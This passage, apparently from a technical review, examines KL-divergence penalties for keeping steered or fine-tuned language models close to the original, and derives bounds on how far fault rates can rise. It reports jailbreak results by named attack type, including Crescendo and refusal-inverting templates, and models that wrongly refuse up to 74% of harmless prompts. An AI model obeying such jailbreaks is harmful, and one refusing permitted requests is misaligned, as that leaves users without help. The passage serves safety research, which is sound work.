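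Suppose, as a simple linear approximation, that the training data would normally shift the activations by 3 units along the trait's direction. If the vector supplies all 3, the adapter learns no shift, and removing the vector leaves the model as it was before training. If the vector supplies 5, the adapter learns a shift of −2, which remains after the vector is removed. Too strong a vector would therefore leave the model with less of the trait than it had before training.

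*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on medical data that do not encourage sycophancy or hallucination, while steering it towards those traits. Both traits fell from their original levels to about zero. This change was welcome, and MMLU accuracy hardly moved, but steering towards a useful trait during training might suppress that trait too.

The researchers also compared the method with ordinary steering after training. The task was to learn 1,000 facts from after the model's training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. Training on unfamiliar facts also made the model hallucinate more, and they adjusted each method until hallucination returned to its original level.

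| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93 |
| Steering after training | 2.0 | 37 |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79 |

Steering after training also lowered MMLU accuracy, whereas preventative steering did not. Preventative steering avoids the usual loss of quality because the finished model has no vector disturbing its activations. But it must be applied during fine-tuning, and the developer can no longer change k for each request.

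Steering during training can also fail badly in reinforcement learning. In Kaczér and colleagues' maths experiment, the model got 66.3% right before training and only 38.3% after training with the evil vector at α = 5. At α = 1 it learned nothing. In reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes itself, and strong steering probably damaged those answers. With a system prompt that asked for evil behaviour, the model got 91.0% right, so the trait alone is unlikely to be the cause.

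### When the wanted change is broad too

Emergent misalignment is a favourable test for a KL penalty because nearly every change outside the training domain is unwanted. In other cases, developers often want a new behaviour to spread. For instance, a model trained to answer in French should do so whatever the subject. The KL penalty discourages these changes as well as harmful ones.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on this problem. Each used training data with a wanted and an unwanted trait, both of which spread to other prompts. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The aim was to train a model that answers every prompt in French without becoming misaligned.

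The KL baseline added λ times the reverse KL on neutral prompts from No Robots, a general instruction dataset, to the training loss. Most experiments used 1,000 of these examples. For each experiment, the reported result was the best from λ = 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, scored as the model's gain in the wanted trait minus its gain in the unwanted trait, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Even after this selection, KL was the worst of the four existing methods on average. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave better trade-offs.

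The new method in their paper resembles preventative steering but replaces the vector with a LoRA. They first train this inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and finally discard it. It strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but the model kept less of the wanted trait than with preventative steering. The confidence intervals are wide, so its advantage over the best older methods is uncertain. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so KL ranked last on average but not in every experiment.

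In an earlier paper, *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a limited amount of alignment data, meaning examples of the good behaviour that training should preserve. A simple KL penalty on this data beat more sophisticated methods, while adding the same kind of data to the training mix did not prevent misalignment. One test aimed to stop the model from becoming sycophantic, using alignment data that showed it correcting users' mistakes about capital cities.

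The choice of text could explain why the two comparisons disagree. Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty to examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep, while Riché and colleagues applied it to neutral text. On neutral text, the penalty applies to a wanted switch to French as much as to any other change.

The comparison also shows how a KL penalty differs from adding training data. Ordinary training on an example answer teaches the model to write that answer, including its style. A KL penalty on the same answer trains the model only to continue it as the original model would. The difference matters when the answers come from a source other than the original model. Kaczér and colleagues found a related effect with interleaving, which mixes harmless answers into the training data. Adding more answers from another source made the model less coherent, while adding answers from the original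 model did not.

### Refusing part of a topic

Some deployments need a model to refuse some requests about a subject and answer others. A public-sector assistant, for example, might have to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 LoRAs on Qwen3-8B to learn this kind of boundary. They call the method boundary-aware self-distillation because the model learns largely from its own answers and some of the training data are close to the boundary.

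The two kinds of prompt get different losses:

loss on harmful prompts = cross-entropy on a refusal

loss on benign prompts = KL( original model || adapted model )

The refusals came from the original model, which was told to refuse each harmful request, and a safety classifier checked the responses. If a response failed the check, one version of the method prompted the model again with stronger instructions. The loss on benign prompts is a forward KL divergence, and the reference is the same model with the adapter switched off.

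Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too broadly. In one run, refusals of harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous, up from 2% before training.

Adding benign prompts with the KL loss reduced this problem, and the choice of prompts again made a large difference. For one set, a language model rewrote harmful requests as similar but acceptable ones. Adding about 5,000 of these lowered wrongful refusals on unseen requests of the same kind from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals of the matching harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

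The answers used to compute the KL also mattered. With general benign prompts and answers from another source, the model refused 15.2% of the XSTest prompts. It refused 5.2% when López-Ávila and colleagues used answers from the original Qwen model instead. This fits the chain rule for forward KL, in which the text before each token should come from the original model. However, a classifier had also checked the new answers, so their source may not explain the whole improvement.

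These experiments vary the data but not the loss. No run trained on the same benign answers with cross-entropy, so the benefit could come from having suitable benign examples, with the KL penalty adding little.

### Was the penalty what preserved the rest?

A model that keeps its other abilities after KL-penalised training might have kept them without the penalty. Colasurdo and colleagues tested this on Janus-Pro-7B, which uses the same main network to answer questions about images and to generate them. They trained rank-32 LoRAs to generate images in an anime style, with a KL penalty, one of three alternative losses, or no regulariser, and then measured abilities that the training had not targeted.

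| Regulariser | Distance from target style | Perplexity on English text | MMLU (%) | MME, image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 13.71 | 49.2 | 1785 |
| None | 0.155 | 13.67 | 49.5 | 1783 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.139 | 14.05 | 48.5 | 1781 |
| Squared difference in token scores | 0.216 | 13.70 | 49.6 | 1798 |
| KL | 0.108 | 13.78 | 49.7 | 1796 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.148 | 13.74 | 49.8 | 1767 |

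The untrained abilities stayed close to the original model's in every row. The largest shift, in perplexity with the weight penalty, was about 1.6 standard errors. The standard errors are 0.21 for perplexity, 1.3 points for MMLU and 31 points for MME. The KL penalty helped the model learn the style, but it was not what preserved the other abilities. Most of these results come from single runs, and small losses could have gone undetected.

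The KL penalty in this comparison covered only image tokens, the output being trained, and left the model's text unconstrained. This mattered when Colasurdo and colleagues trained one adapter first on Welsh and then on the anime style. The second stage raised perplexity on English text from 12.2 to 230, and the model produced only blank space when asked to continue a sentence. Repeating that stage with an extra KL term on English text prevented this damage, keeping perplexity at 13.5, and the model learned the style just as well.

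The English KL penalty did not preserve the Welsh ability gained in the first stage. That stage had lowered perplexity on Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6, but the second stage raised it to 169 with the penalty and 4,634 without it. The penalty's reference is the model with the adapter switched off. This is the model before any adapter training, when it performed poorly on Welsh, so the reference cannot protect anything the adapter has learned. A developer who trains in stages would have to save the model from the previous stage and use that as the reference instead.

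## Can quality be kept without such an adapter?

A developer can keep much of a steered model's quality without training a KTS adapter by limiting the steering strength, searching for a vector that changes the output probabilities less, steering only suspicious requests, or replacing the vector with an adapter that produces the wanted behaviour directly. Stickland and colleagues tested selective steering alongside KTS. With a good classifier, answer quality did not fall, but steering prevented almost no jailbreaks. Studies of the other options did not include KTS as a baseline, so we can compare only their mechanisms and resource requirements with those of KTS.

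### Limiting the strength at each token

A lower steering strength does less damage, but a fixed reduction also weakens steering where the developer needs it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, adjust the strength to the text instead. They steer agents, here models that act in simulated households, shops and laboratories, with vectors built from records of successful and failed attempts. From a fixed list of strengths, they choose

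the largest k for which KL( original || steered with kv ) ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold and both next-token distributions follow the same text.

Suppose again that the first word is either "Sure" or "Sorry", and that steering raises the score of "Sorry" by k. The threshold is 0.05 nats and the list of values for k is 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. On a harmless question, where "Sorry" starts at 0.1%, the rule selects k = 4 and the probability rises to about 5%. On a jailbreak where the model is undecided, the rule selects k = 0.5 and the probability rises only from 50% to 62%. The limit is tightest where steering could change the outcome, but it still permits some needless refusals. KTS avoids part of this problem because its loss covers only benign prompts.

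On Qwen3-8B, Zhao and colleagues' method raised the average score over four agent benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, while an ordinary difference-of-means vector lowered it to 22.8. The two methods also build their vectors differently, so the comparison does not show how much the KL limit contributed.

Finding the steering strength took 130 milliseconds. All the preparation for steering, including this search, took about 293 milliseconds before the model began to write, almost exactly as long as giving the agent written instructions. The formula sets a limit for each token, but the timings list the search as one step before generation. Running it at every token at that speed would add 26 seconds to a 200-token answer.

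### Calculating a safe strength in advance

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, avoid the search by calculating one steering strength before the model is used. They aim to shorten the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They collected 50 pairs of verbose and concise solutions to maths problems, using GPT-4o to write the concise ones, and built the steering vector from the average difference in activations between the two.

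The calculation needs two numbers. The first, a, measures how strongly the vector changes the token scores: it is the length of the change in all scores per unit of k, for very small k. The second, L, measures how much this sensitivity varies as k grows. For a limit of ε on the forward KL, the strength is

k_raw = (a/L)x, where x³ + x² = 4εL²/a⁴

k_max = (1 − L k_raw / 4a) k_raw

or zero if this is negative. If L is small, the formula reduces to about 2√ε / a. Azizi and colleagues estimate a and L from 50 activations in a few seconds.

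The limit ε is set to 0.001 nats, which is very strict. In the nearly linear case, the vector of token scores can move a distance of only 0.063, so the odds between any two tokens change by less than 10%. A model that was about equally likely to comply or refuse would remain so.

The reported effect on reasoning length was nevertheless large. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, steering shortened the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 67%, and accuracy rose by 0.2%. For QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, steering shortened the output by 46% on GSM8K and 51% on the harder MATH500 problems, again with no loss of accuracy. Small changes can add up over a long chain of reasoning, which may partly explain the size of the effect.

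The actual KL may also have exceeded the limit. Azizi and colleagues use the median sensitivity for a, so about half of the calibration activations are more sensitive than the formula assumes. If an activation is twice as sensitive as assumed, the KL is about four times as large. The derivation guarantees the limit only if a and L are true upper bounds. Measuring the KL while the model writes would show how often it exceeds the limit.

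### Searching for a less disruptive vector

A developer can also look for a vector that disturbs the output less. OPIUM does this by comparing activations. Entesari and colleagues compare output probabilities in Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimisation (MISVO). MISVO adds a vector u to the activation h just before the matrix W converts the sum into token scores.

Steering then changes the scores by Wu. For a small u, the reverse KL at one token is approximately

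KL(steered || original) ≈ ½ uᵀFu, with F = Wᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )W

Here p holds the original probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the distribution changes in each direction. The expression has a simpler reading, because uᵀFu equals the variance of the score changes when tokens are drawn from the original distribution:

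KL ≈ ½ Var[ (Wu)ᵢ ]

A vector that raises every token's score equally produces score changes with zero variance and leaves the output distribution unchanged. A vector that changes the scores of only very improbable tokens alters the distribution little, and one that separates likely tokens from each other alters it much more.

The three-token example from the first section, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, shows both the use of this formula and its limits. If each entry of u raises the score of one token, these are the results in nats:

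| Vector | Length | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises only token A (0.7) | 0.1 | 0.00105 | 0.00102 |
| Raises only token C (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00047 |
| Raises all three equally | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises only token A (0.7) | 1 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Raises only token C (0.1) | 1 | 0.045 | 0.073 |
| Raises all three equally | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At length 0.1, raising A produces more than twice as much KL as raising C, and the formula is nearly exact. At length 1, the two produce almost the same KL, but the formula still gives a value more than twice as large for A. Entesari and colleagues state that their approximation is local and does not guarantee a small KL after a large intervention.

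MISVO uses the formula as a penalty while it searches for a better answer to a single prompt:

1. Let the original model write a batch of answers, and estimate F at each position from them.
2. Score each answer with a reward, such as the share of software tests it passes.
3. Adjust a separate vector u for each position, so that tokens from the better answers become more likely.
4. Subtract λFu, the gradient of the penalty multiplied by its weight λ.
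5. Write a new batch with the adjusted vectors, and repeat from step 2.
6. Return the best answer from all the batches.

Computing the penalty's gradient takes only matrix multiplications with the original W. This calculation omits the noisy term that comes from steered prefixes. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for answers with a fixed maximum length, the resulting error shrinks with the square of the vectors' norm.

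They tested MISVO on four models: LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). One task used 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and a small reward model scored the answers. The other used 120 programming problems, which they gave to every model except Phi-4. They compared MISVO with the best of an equal number of unsteered answers and with AISP, an earlier method that searches for vectors in the same position.

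Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO had the highest average reward in six of the seven comparisons, including one tie. On the programming problems, its pass rate was 73.9% with LFM2.5, compared with 70.3% for best-of-many sampling, and 76.1% with Gemma 3, compared with 73.9%. With Llama 3, both methods had a pass rate of 73.3%. On the preference task, MISVO beat best-of-many sampling with every model, but AISP beat MISVO with Llama 3. The steered answers were about as repetitive and as relevant to the prompt as the unsteered ones.

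In a separate test on 100 preference prompts, they measured how far each method had moved LFM2.5. The KL is the sum over all the tokens of an answer, measured on text from the original model:

| Method | Reward | Combined length of vectors | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
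| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |

MISVO achieved the highest reward with less than a third of the KL of unpenalised steering. But its vectors were not small. Answers had at most 512 tokens, so the average KL was at least 0.09 nats per token, well above the range where the formula is nearly exact in the three-token example.

The table also doesn't show whether the Fisher matrix found directions with lower KL for the same vector length. If KL grows with the square of vector length, the vectors from the length penalty would have a KL of about 46 nats at MISVO's length, almost the same as MISVO. That penalty may have been too strong, and a weaker one might have worked as well. The reward is also a generous measure, because the same reward model guided the search and scored the result.

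The main obstacle to everyday use is the time and memory MISVO needs. It generated 256 answers to each prompt on the two smaller models and 1,024 on the two larger ones, and it used more memory than the baselines. That may be acceptable for a difficult programming problem, but it is far too slow for steering ordinary chat. A developer could instead use the Fisher penalty to optimise a single refusal vector and reuse it for all later requests. Entesari and colleagues do not test this, and if the vector were applied at an earlier layer, F would also have to account for all the layers that follow.

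### Steering only suspicious requests

Stickland and colleagues got the main KTS results without the classifier that would flag suspicious requests in practice. In a separate experiment, they added one of two classifiers.

One classifier was a logistic probe, which computes the probability that a prompt is harmful from its activation at layer 20. It was trained on 7,500 prompts, half of them benign and half potentially toxic, and half of all the prompts were wrapped in jailbreak templates. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that roughly doubled the memory needed. Both often missed attacks. The probe flagged only 67% of the prompts in the jailbreak test and Llama Guard 2 only 70%, partly because some of those prompts are not clearly harmful. On MT-Bench, the probe wrongly flagged 20% of the questions and Llama Guard 2 flagged none.

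These are the results at k = −0.5. Without steering, the original model scored 6.53 on MT-Bench with a jailbreak ASR of 20.3%.

| Model | Classifier | MT-Bench | Jailbreak ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 6.05 | 19.3 |
| Original | Probe | 6.43 | 19.6 |
| Original | Llama Guard 2 | 6.53 | 20.0 |
| KTS | None | 6.43 | 17.7 |
| KTS | Probe | 6.59 | 19.6 |
| KTS | Llama Guard 2 | 6.63 | 19.2 |

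Stickland and colleagues call the original model with Llama Guard 2 comparable to KTS without a classifier. It scores 0.10 points higher on MT-Bench, but its ASR is also 2.3 points higher, only 0.3 points below the unsteered model's. The classifier preserved quality because it never triggered steering on MT-Bench, but it left almost no safety gain. Adding Llama Guard 2 to the KTS model likewise removed more than half of the drop in ASR. All these differences in ASR are small enough that they could be largely due to chance.

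The quality results follow from simple arithmetic. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of ordinary requests, then

average quality = (1 − f) × unsteered score + f × steered score

With the probe, f is 0.2, and the formula gives 6.43 for the original model and 6.59 for KTS, exactly as measured. A classifier reduces the number of damaged answers and KTS improves those that remain, so the two methods work together.

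The probe would also be harder to use in practice than the table suggests. For each prompt, Stickland and colleagues took a finished answer from either the steered or the unsteered model. Steering is applied at layers 2 to 22, including while the model processes the user's prompt, but the probe classifies the prompt only at layer 20. A live system would have to process a flagged prompt again from layer 2, or leave the prompt unsteered at most of these layers. Probes at earlier layers would avoid this, but they did not classify well.

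### Varying the strength within a text

A classifier for whole prompts still adds the same vector to every token of a flagged conversation. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make the decision separately for each token and layer. Their method, DSAS, multiplies the steering by a gate g(h) between 0 and 1. For an ordinary steering vector this gives

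h' = h + g(h)kv

The gate is a logistic classifier trained on texts that show the unwanted behaviour and on a control set of neutral texts. It opens in proportion to how much an activation resembles those from the first group. The control set matters most when the target behaviour is narrow. For example, a refusal vector targets refusals and should leave ordinary answers alone, but a gate trained without ordinary answers could let the vector push them towards refusal.

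One weakness is that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each gate on the average activation of a whole text but apply it to single tokens, whose activations vary more. They use the average because a toxic text contains many harmless words and nobody has labelled which tokens are at fault. If a layer's activations don't separate toxic from harmless text, its gate stays near 0.5 and applies about half the steering everywhere, unless the developer turns off steering at that layer.

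In the reported experiments, DSAS improved the trade-off between reducing toxic output and preserving quality for several existing steering methods, and it did better than three other conditional methods. The gate adds little computation, about two operations per entry of the activation. It is also easy to inspect, because one can see which tokens were steered and how strongly.

They also trained the gates and the steering together. Without a penalty on changes to the control texts' activations, nearly all the gates opened fully, and the method became ordinary steering. Adding the penalty prevented this. It serves the same purpose as the KL term on benign prompts in KTS, but here the trained gates control when steering is applied, whereas the KTS adapter has to compensate for steering that is always on. A KTS adapter could still help when a gate opens by mistake.

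### Replacing the vector with an adjustable adapter

A trained adapter's strength can also be adjusted. The developer multiplies the LoRA's contribution, BAh, by a strength α, which can be set separately for each user. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, built such an adapter to make models safer, without using a KL penalty or training it on any harmful requests or jailbreaks.

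They started from the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, known as Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents, or 45 million tokens, in which an AI follows these principles in difficult situations. It wrote a control collection of similar size and style from a handbook on careful work, which has no ethical content. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one rank-4 LoRA on each collection and subtracted the second from the first:

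W' = W + α( B_C A_C − B_K A_K )

C stands for the constitution and K for the control. The subtraction should remove what the two have in common, such as the style of synthetic text. For Qwen3.5-4B, the result has about 426,000 parameters, or 0.01% of the model's. Lowet and Kurzeja trained the LoRAs on the base model, which has had no chat training, and then used them on the chat model without further training.

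The table shows how many percentage points each method lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3.5-4B. The adapter's figures are averages over three training runs at α = 1.

| Attack | Unsteered ASR (%) | Refusal vector | Safety system prompt | Constitutional adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request rephrased in the past tense | 35.2 | 22.1 | 23.7 | 22.4 |
| Templates that invert refusals | 56.0 | 34.4 | 20.5 | 55.1 |
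| Best of 75 random variations | 76.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Crescendo, a gradual conversation | 99.2 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 23.9 |
| ActorAttack, an adaptive conversation | 95.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 36.2 |

The adapter's advantage is clearest in long conversations, where the refusal vector and the system prompt barely helped. Even with the adapter, about three-quarters of the Crescendo attacks succeeded, and the reduction in their success rate ranged from 16 to 34 points across training runs. The effects were generally smaller and less consistent in three other model families, and no model tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

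The adapter also harmed ordinary use. At α = 1, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, about as much as with the refusal vector and somewhat more than with the system prompts. Scores on general knowledge and school maths hardly changed, but the model solved fewer programming tasks and made more mistakes when calling software tools. Some of the additional programming failures may be refusals, since adapters trained directly on the chat model often refused to write the code, whereas those trained on the base model often complied.

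Lowering α reduces both these side effects and the protection. Lowet and Kurzeja tried strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 and found a smooth trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. The LoRA did better than the refusal vector against attacks spread over a conversation at every strength they tried. They suggest that a provider could raise α for a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks and leave it low for everyone else.

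Steering vectors take less computation than a separate adapter for each request, but this advantage shrinks with the constitutional adapter, which is much smaller than the rank-128 LoRAs in the KTS experiments. If all requests share one adapter and differ only in α, the server can calculate BAh for the whole batch and then scale each result by its request's α. Vectors keep their advantage when requests need many different behaviours, since each new behaviour would need its own adapter and training data.

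### When does a KTS adapter repay its training cost?

Whether the KTS adapter is worth 12 hours of training depends first on how often ordinary requests are steered. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of them, the adapter raises the average MT-Bench score at k = −0.5 by about 0.38f points, leaving aside the difference between the unsteered models. That is 0.38 points when steering is always on, 0.08 at the probe's error rate of 20%, and 0.004 at an error rate of 1%. With a classifier as accurate as Llama Guard 2 was on MT-Bench, there would be no quality loss for the adapter to reduce. However, the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed among users, and a provider may still want the adapter if the classifier repeatedly flags the same people, for instance because they work in medicine or security.

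The steering must also be of moderate strength. Mild steering does too little damage to justify the training, and strong steering harms even the KTS model's answers. If the target behaviour needs strong steering, a trained adapter is likely to be the better choice.

The choice also depends on how often the adapter will be reused. For a single, lasting change such as refusing more harmful requests, DPO worked better, and one KTS adapter takes about as long to produce as 14 DPO adapters. KTS therefore makes most sense for a provider that expects to steer many behaviours, or behaviours it cannot yet name, and needs each new vector to work within minutes. This saves time only if the new vectors still work with the adapter. The evidence for this so far covers only refusal and sycophancy on one model, so a careful provider would have to test every vector before using it.

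Each new version of the model may require another 12-hour run. Constitutional adapters still worked when moved from a base model to its chat version, so a KTS adapter might also work after a small model update, but Stickland and colleagues did not test this.

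## What does a small KL divergence guarantee about behaviour?

A small KL divergence between a steered model's responses and the original's limits how far the probability of any behaviour can move, but this limit is loose for rare faults. If the original model commits a fault in one in 1,000 responses, a steered model with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats per response can commit it in about one in 27. The limit is also tight only where the KL is small, and an adapter's training keeps it small only on average, over a particular set of prompts, vectors and texts.

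### The limit for one prompt

Take any yes/no property of a response, such as whether it contains dangerous instructions. On a given prompt, let q be the probability that the original model's response has this property, and p the probability for the steered model. Sorting all possible responses into two groups throws information away, and throwing information away can never increase a KL divergence. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to whether a model's solution to a maths problem is correct. For reverse KL it gives

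KL(steered || original) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For forward KL, p and q change places on the right-hand side. The largest p that satisfies the inequality is a ceiling on the steered model's fault rate. For a fault with q = 0.1%, the ceilings are:

| KL per response (nats) | Ceiling from reverse KL | Ceiling from forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 10% |
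| 1 | 22% | 64% |
| 2 | 39% | 87% |

These figures are for whole responses, while training losses are usually averages per token. A reverse KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which allows a fault rate of 39%, so long responses need a stricter limit per token than short ones. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) similarly uses a per-token limit to bound the KL of whole responses from a mixture of two models. The mixture takes a token from the first model wherever the two differ by at most ε nats, and from the second model elsewhere. Its KL from the second model is at most ε times the average number of tokens that the first model supplies.

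Forward KL allows a higher fault rate than reverse KL because it averages over the original model's responses, which almost never contain the fault. It therefore depends mainly on how much probability the steered model takes away from all other responses, and taking away 10% adds about −ln(0.9), or 0.105 nats. Reverse KL also depends on how rare the fault was in the original model, but only logarithmically. If the fault's original probability is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, a reverse KL of 0.1 nats still allows a fault rate of 1.2%.

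### Ceilings and actual fault rates

None of these figures predicts what a steered model will do, because a reverse KL of 0.1 nats is also compatible with a fault rate of zero. The fault rate would reach the ceiling only if steering multiplied the probability of every faulty response by one factor and that of every other response by another. Real steering also changes wording, length and tone. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which concerns safety training for reasoning models, splits the total KL into the two-group term above and a term for the changes within each group. For a given total KL, a larger within-group term means the fault rate can rise less.

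A simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, follows from the same split:

|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction and for every yes/no property at once. At a KL of 0.1 nats, it limits any change in probability to 22 percentage points. This is nearly exact for a behaviour that the original model shows half the time, where the two-group formula gives a maximum of 72.0% and Pinsker gives 72.4%. It is much too loose for the one-in-1,000 fault, where the two-group formula gives a maximum of 3.7% and Pinsker gives 22.5%. From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's inequality doesn't rule out any change in probability.

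Pinsker's inequality also limits how much an average score can change, as long as the scale has a minimum and a maximum. If a judge grades answers from 0 to 10, a KL of 0.1 nats per response can change the average grade by at most 2.2 points. The original Llama model lost less than that on MT-Bench at k = −0.75, so a developer could not have used such a bound to predict whether quality would be preserved.

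The inequality also gives the minimum KL divergence needed for a change that the developer wants. Raising the probability of a refusal from 10% to 90% on some prompt requires at least 1.76 nats, whichever direction the divergence is measured in. A limit strict enough to rule out rare faults on every prompt would therefore rule out most useful steering. KTS avoids this problem only by restricting its penalty to benign prompts, which leaves the KL divergence on other prompts unconstrained.

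### Averages and the worst case

Training minimises the average KL divergence over prompts, so the divergence can still be large on rare prompts. If it is 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the average is 0.001 nats. On the affected prompts, 10 nats is enough to make a fault that occurred in one output in 1,000 occur every time, which requires ln(1000), or 6.9 nats. A developer who checked 1,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing every affected prompt.

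A small average KL still limits how much behaviour can change on typical prompts. KL is never negative, so an average of 0.001 nats means that at most 1% of prompts can have a KL of 0.1 nats or more. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies Pinsker's inequality to the event of a harmful response and then averages over prompts. *NeuronGuard* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a model that has lost some of its neurons. Both calculations bound the average change. At 0.001 nats, the probability of any given fault changes by at most 2.2 percentage points on average. This may be enough for a provider concerned about ordinary users, but it helps little against attackers, who search for exceptional prompts and share the ones they find.

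The KL for a single prompt is also an average, taken over the possible responses. In the 3.7% example, most responses become slightly less likely and a few become 37 times as likely. Limiting the maximum divergence is stricter because it restricts the change for each response separately. If no response may become more than e^0.1 times as likely, the fault rate can rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) shows when a small KL divergence tightly limits how often a steered model produces faulty responses. The log of the ratio between the steered and original models' probabilities must be nearly the same for almost all responses. Suppose the log ratio averages 0.1 and stays between 0.05 and 0.15 for all but 0.1% of the steered model's responses. If the original model's fault rate is 0.1%, the steered model's is at most e^0.15 × 0.1% + 0.1%,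 or about 0.2%. A developer could check the spread of the log ratios as well as their average, but confirming that only 0.1% of responses fall outside the range takes thousands of samples.

### Prompts, vectors and strengths outside the training data

A bound for the training prompts doesn't apply to other prompts. *ThinkSafe* acknowledges two gaps. Fine-tuning on a finite dataset may not achieve a small error on new prompts of the same kind, and even if it does, the result may not carry over to a different kind. The second gap is intended in KTS, because Stickland and colleagues rely on jailbreaks being unlike the training data so that steering still works on them. But benign prompts, such as a long legal document or a question in Faroese, may be at least as unlike UltraChat as a jailbreak is.

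KTS also averages over vectors and strengths. If the KL grows with the square of the steering strength k, its average over strengths drawn uniformly from −c to c is a third of its value at c. A developer who steers at full strength should therefore expect about three times the average KL, even with a vector from the training list. There is no bound for a vector outside the list. The sycophancy results are encouraging evidence that the adapter's benefit transfers to new vectors, but they come from only one such vector.

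Entesari and colleagues show that if the vector u is added just before the final matrix W, as in MISVO, the KL at each token is at most half the squared length of Wu, whatever the prompt. If Wu has length 0.1, the KL is at most 0.005 nats per token, or 1 nat over 200 tokens, so the fault's rate could still rise from 1 in 1,000 to 22%. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can amplify the change, and no such simple formula applies.

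### Fixed text

KTS computes its loss on conversations that neither model wrote, so by the chain rule this loss is not the KL divergence, in either direction, between the two models' distributions over whole responses.

Suppose steering makes the model begin 5% of its answers with an odd token, to which the original model gives a probability of 0.0001, and everything after that token is nonsense. Answers in the fixed conversations never begin with that token, so the loss is 0.26 nats at the first position and zero afterwards. Averaged over 200 tokens, this is 0.0013 nats per token, although one answer in 20 is worthless. Reverse KL computed on the steered model's own answers would also count the parts of the nonsense to which the original model gives low probability.

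The loss in *STR* fits the theory better because it is a forward KL on the original model's own answers. But it is averaged, not summed, over at most 128 tokens of each answer. A loss of 0.01 nats per token could therefore mean a total of 1.28 nats for a 128-token opening, for which the forward ceiling is 72%. Forward KL also penalises the odd first token only lightly. The original model almost never writes that token, so the whole change, including the nonsense, adds only about 0.05 nats.

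A developer can estimate the true reverse KL after training by sampling answers from the steered model, computing the probability of each whole answer under both models, and averaging ln(steered probability / original probability). Stickland and colleagues report no KL values for their trained adapter, so readers cannot calculate even a loose upper bound for that adapter from the published results.

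### The original model's own faults

All these bounds are relative to the original model. Without steering, the KTS model was as easy to jailbreak as the original, as it should be if KL training succeeds. The penalty also does not distinguish improvements from damage. If the original complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, a reverse KL of 0.1 nats on that prompt allows compliance to rise to about 40% or fall below 5%.

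When a model is adapted in stages, its divergence from the original can exceed the sum of the divergences at each stage. Suppose a developer trains one adapter against the original model and a second against the first adapted model, with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats at each step. A one-in-1,000 fault can rise to 3.7% in the first step and to 15% in the second. The final model is then 0.61 nats from the original, about three times the sum of the two steps. Using the previous stage's model as the reference protects what the adapter has learned, but it lets the model move further from the original.

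### When an optimiser searches for what the limit permits

The limit that a small KL divergence places on behaviour change matters more when something pushes the model towards that limit. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the behaviour with the highest reward, and developers commonly add a reverse KL penalty to keep it close to a reference model they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection can fail when the reference model only imitates people the developers trust.

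The direction of the KL is part of the problem. Training an imitator on people's behaviour makes KL(people || imitator) small, but this KL can be as low as 0.05 nats even if the imitator spends 5% of its time on an action that people never take. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator, but KL(agent || people) is infinite because the agent also takes that action.

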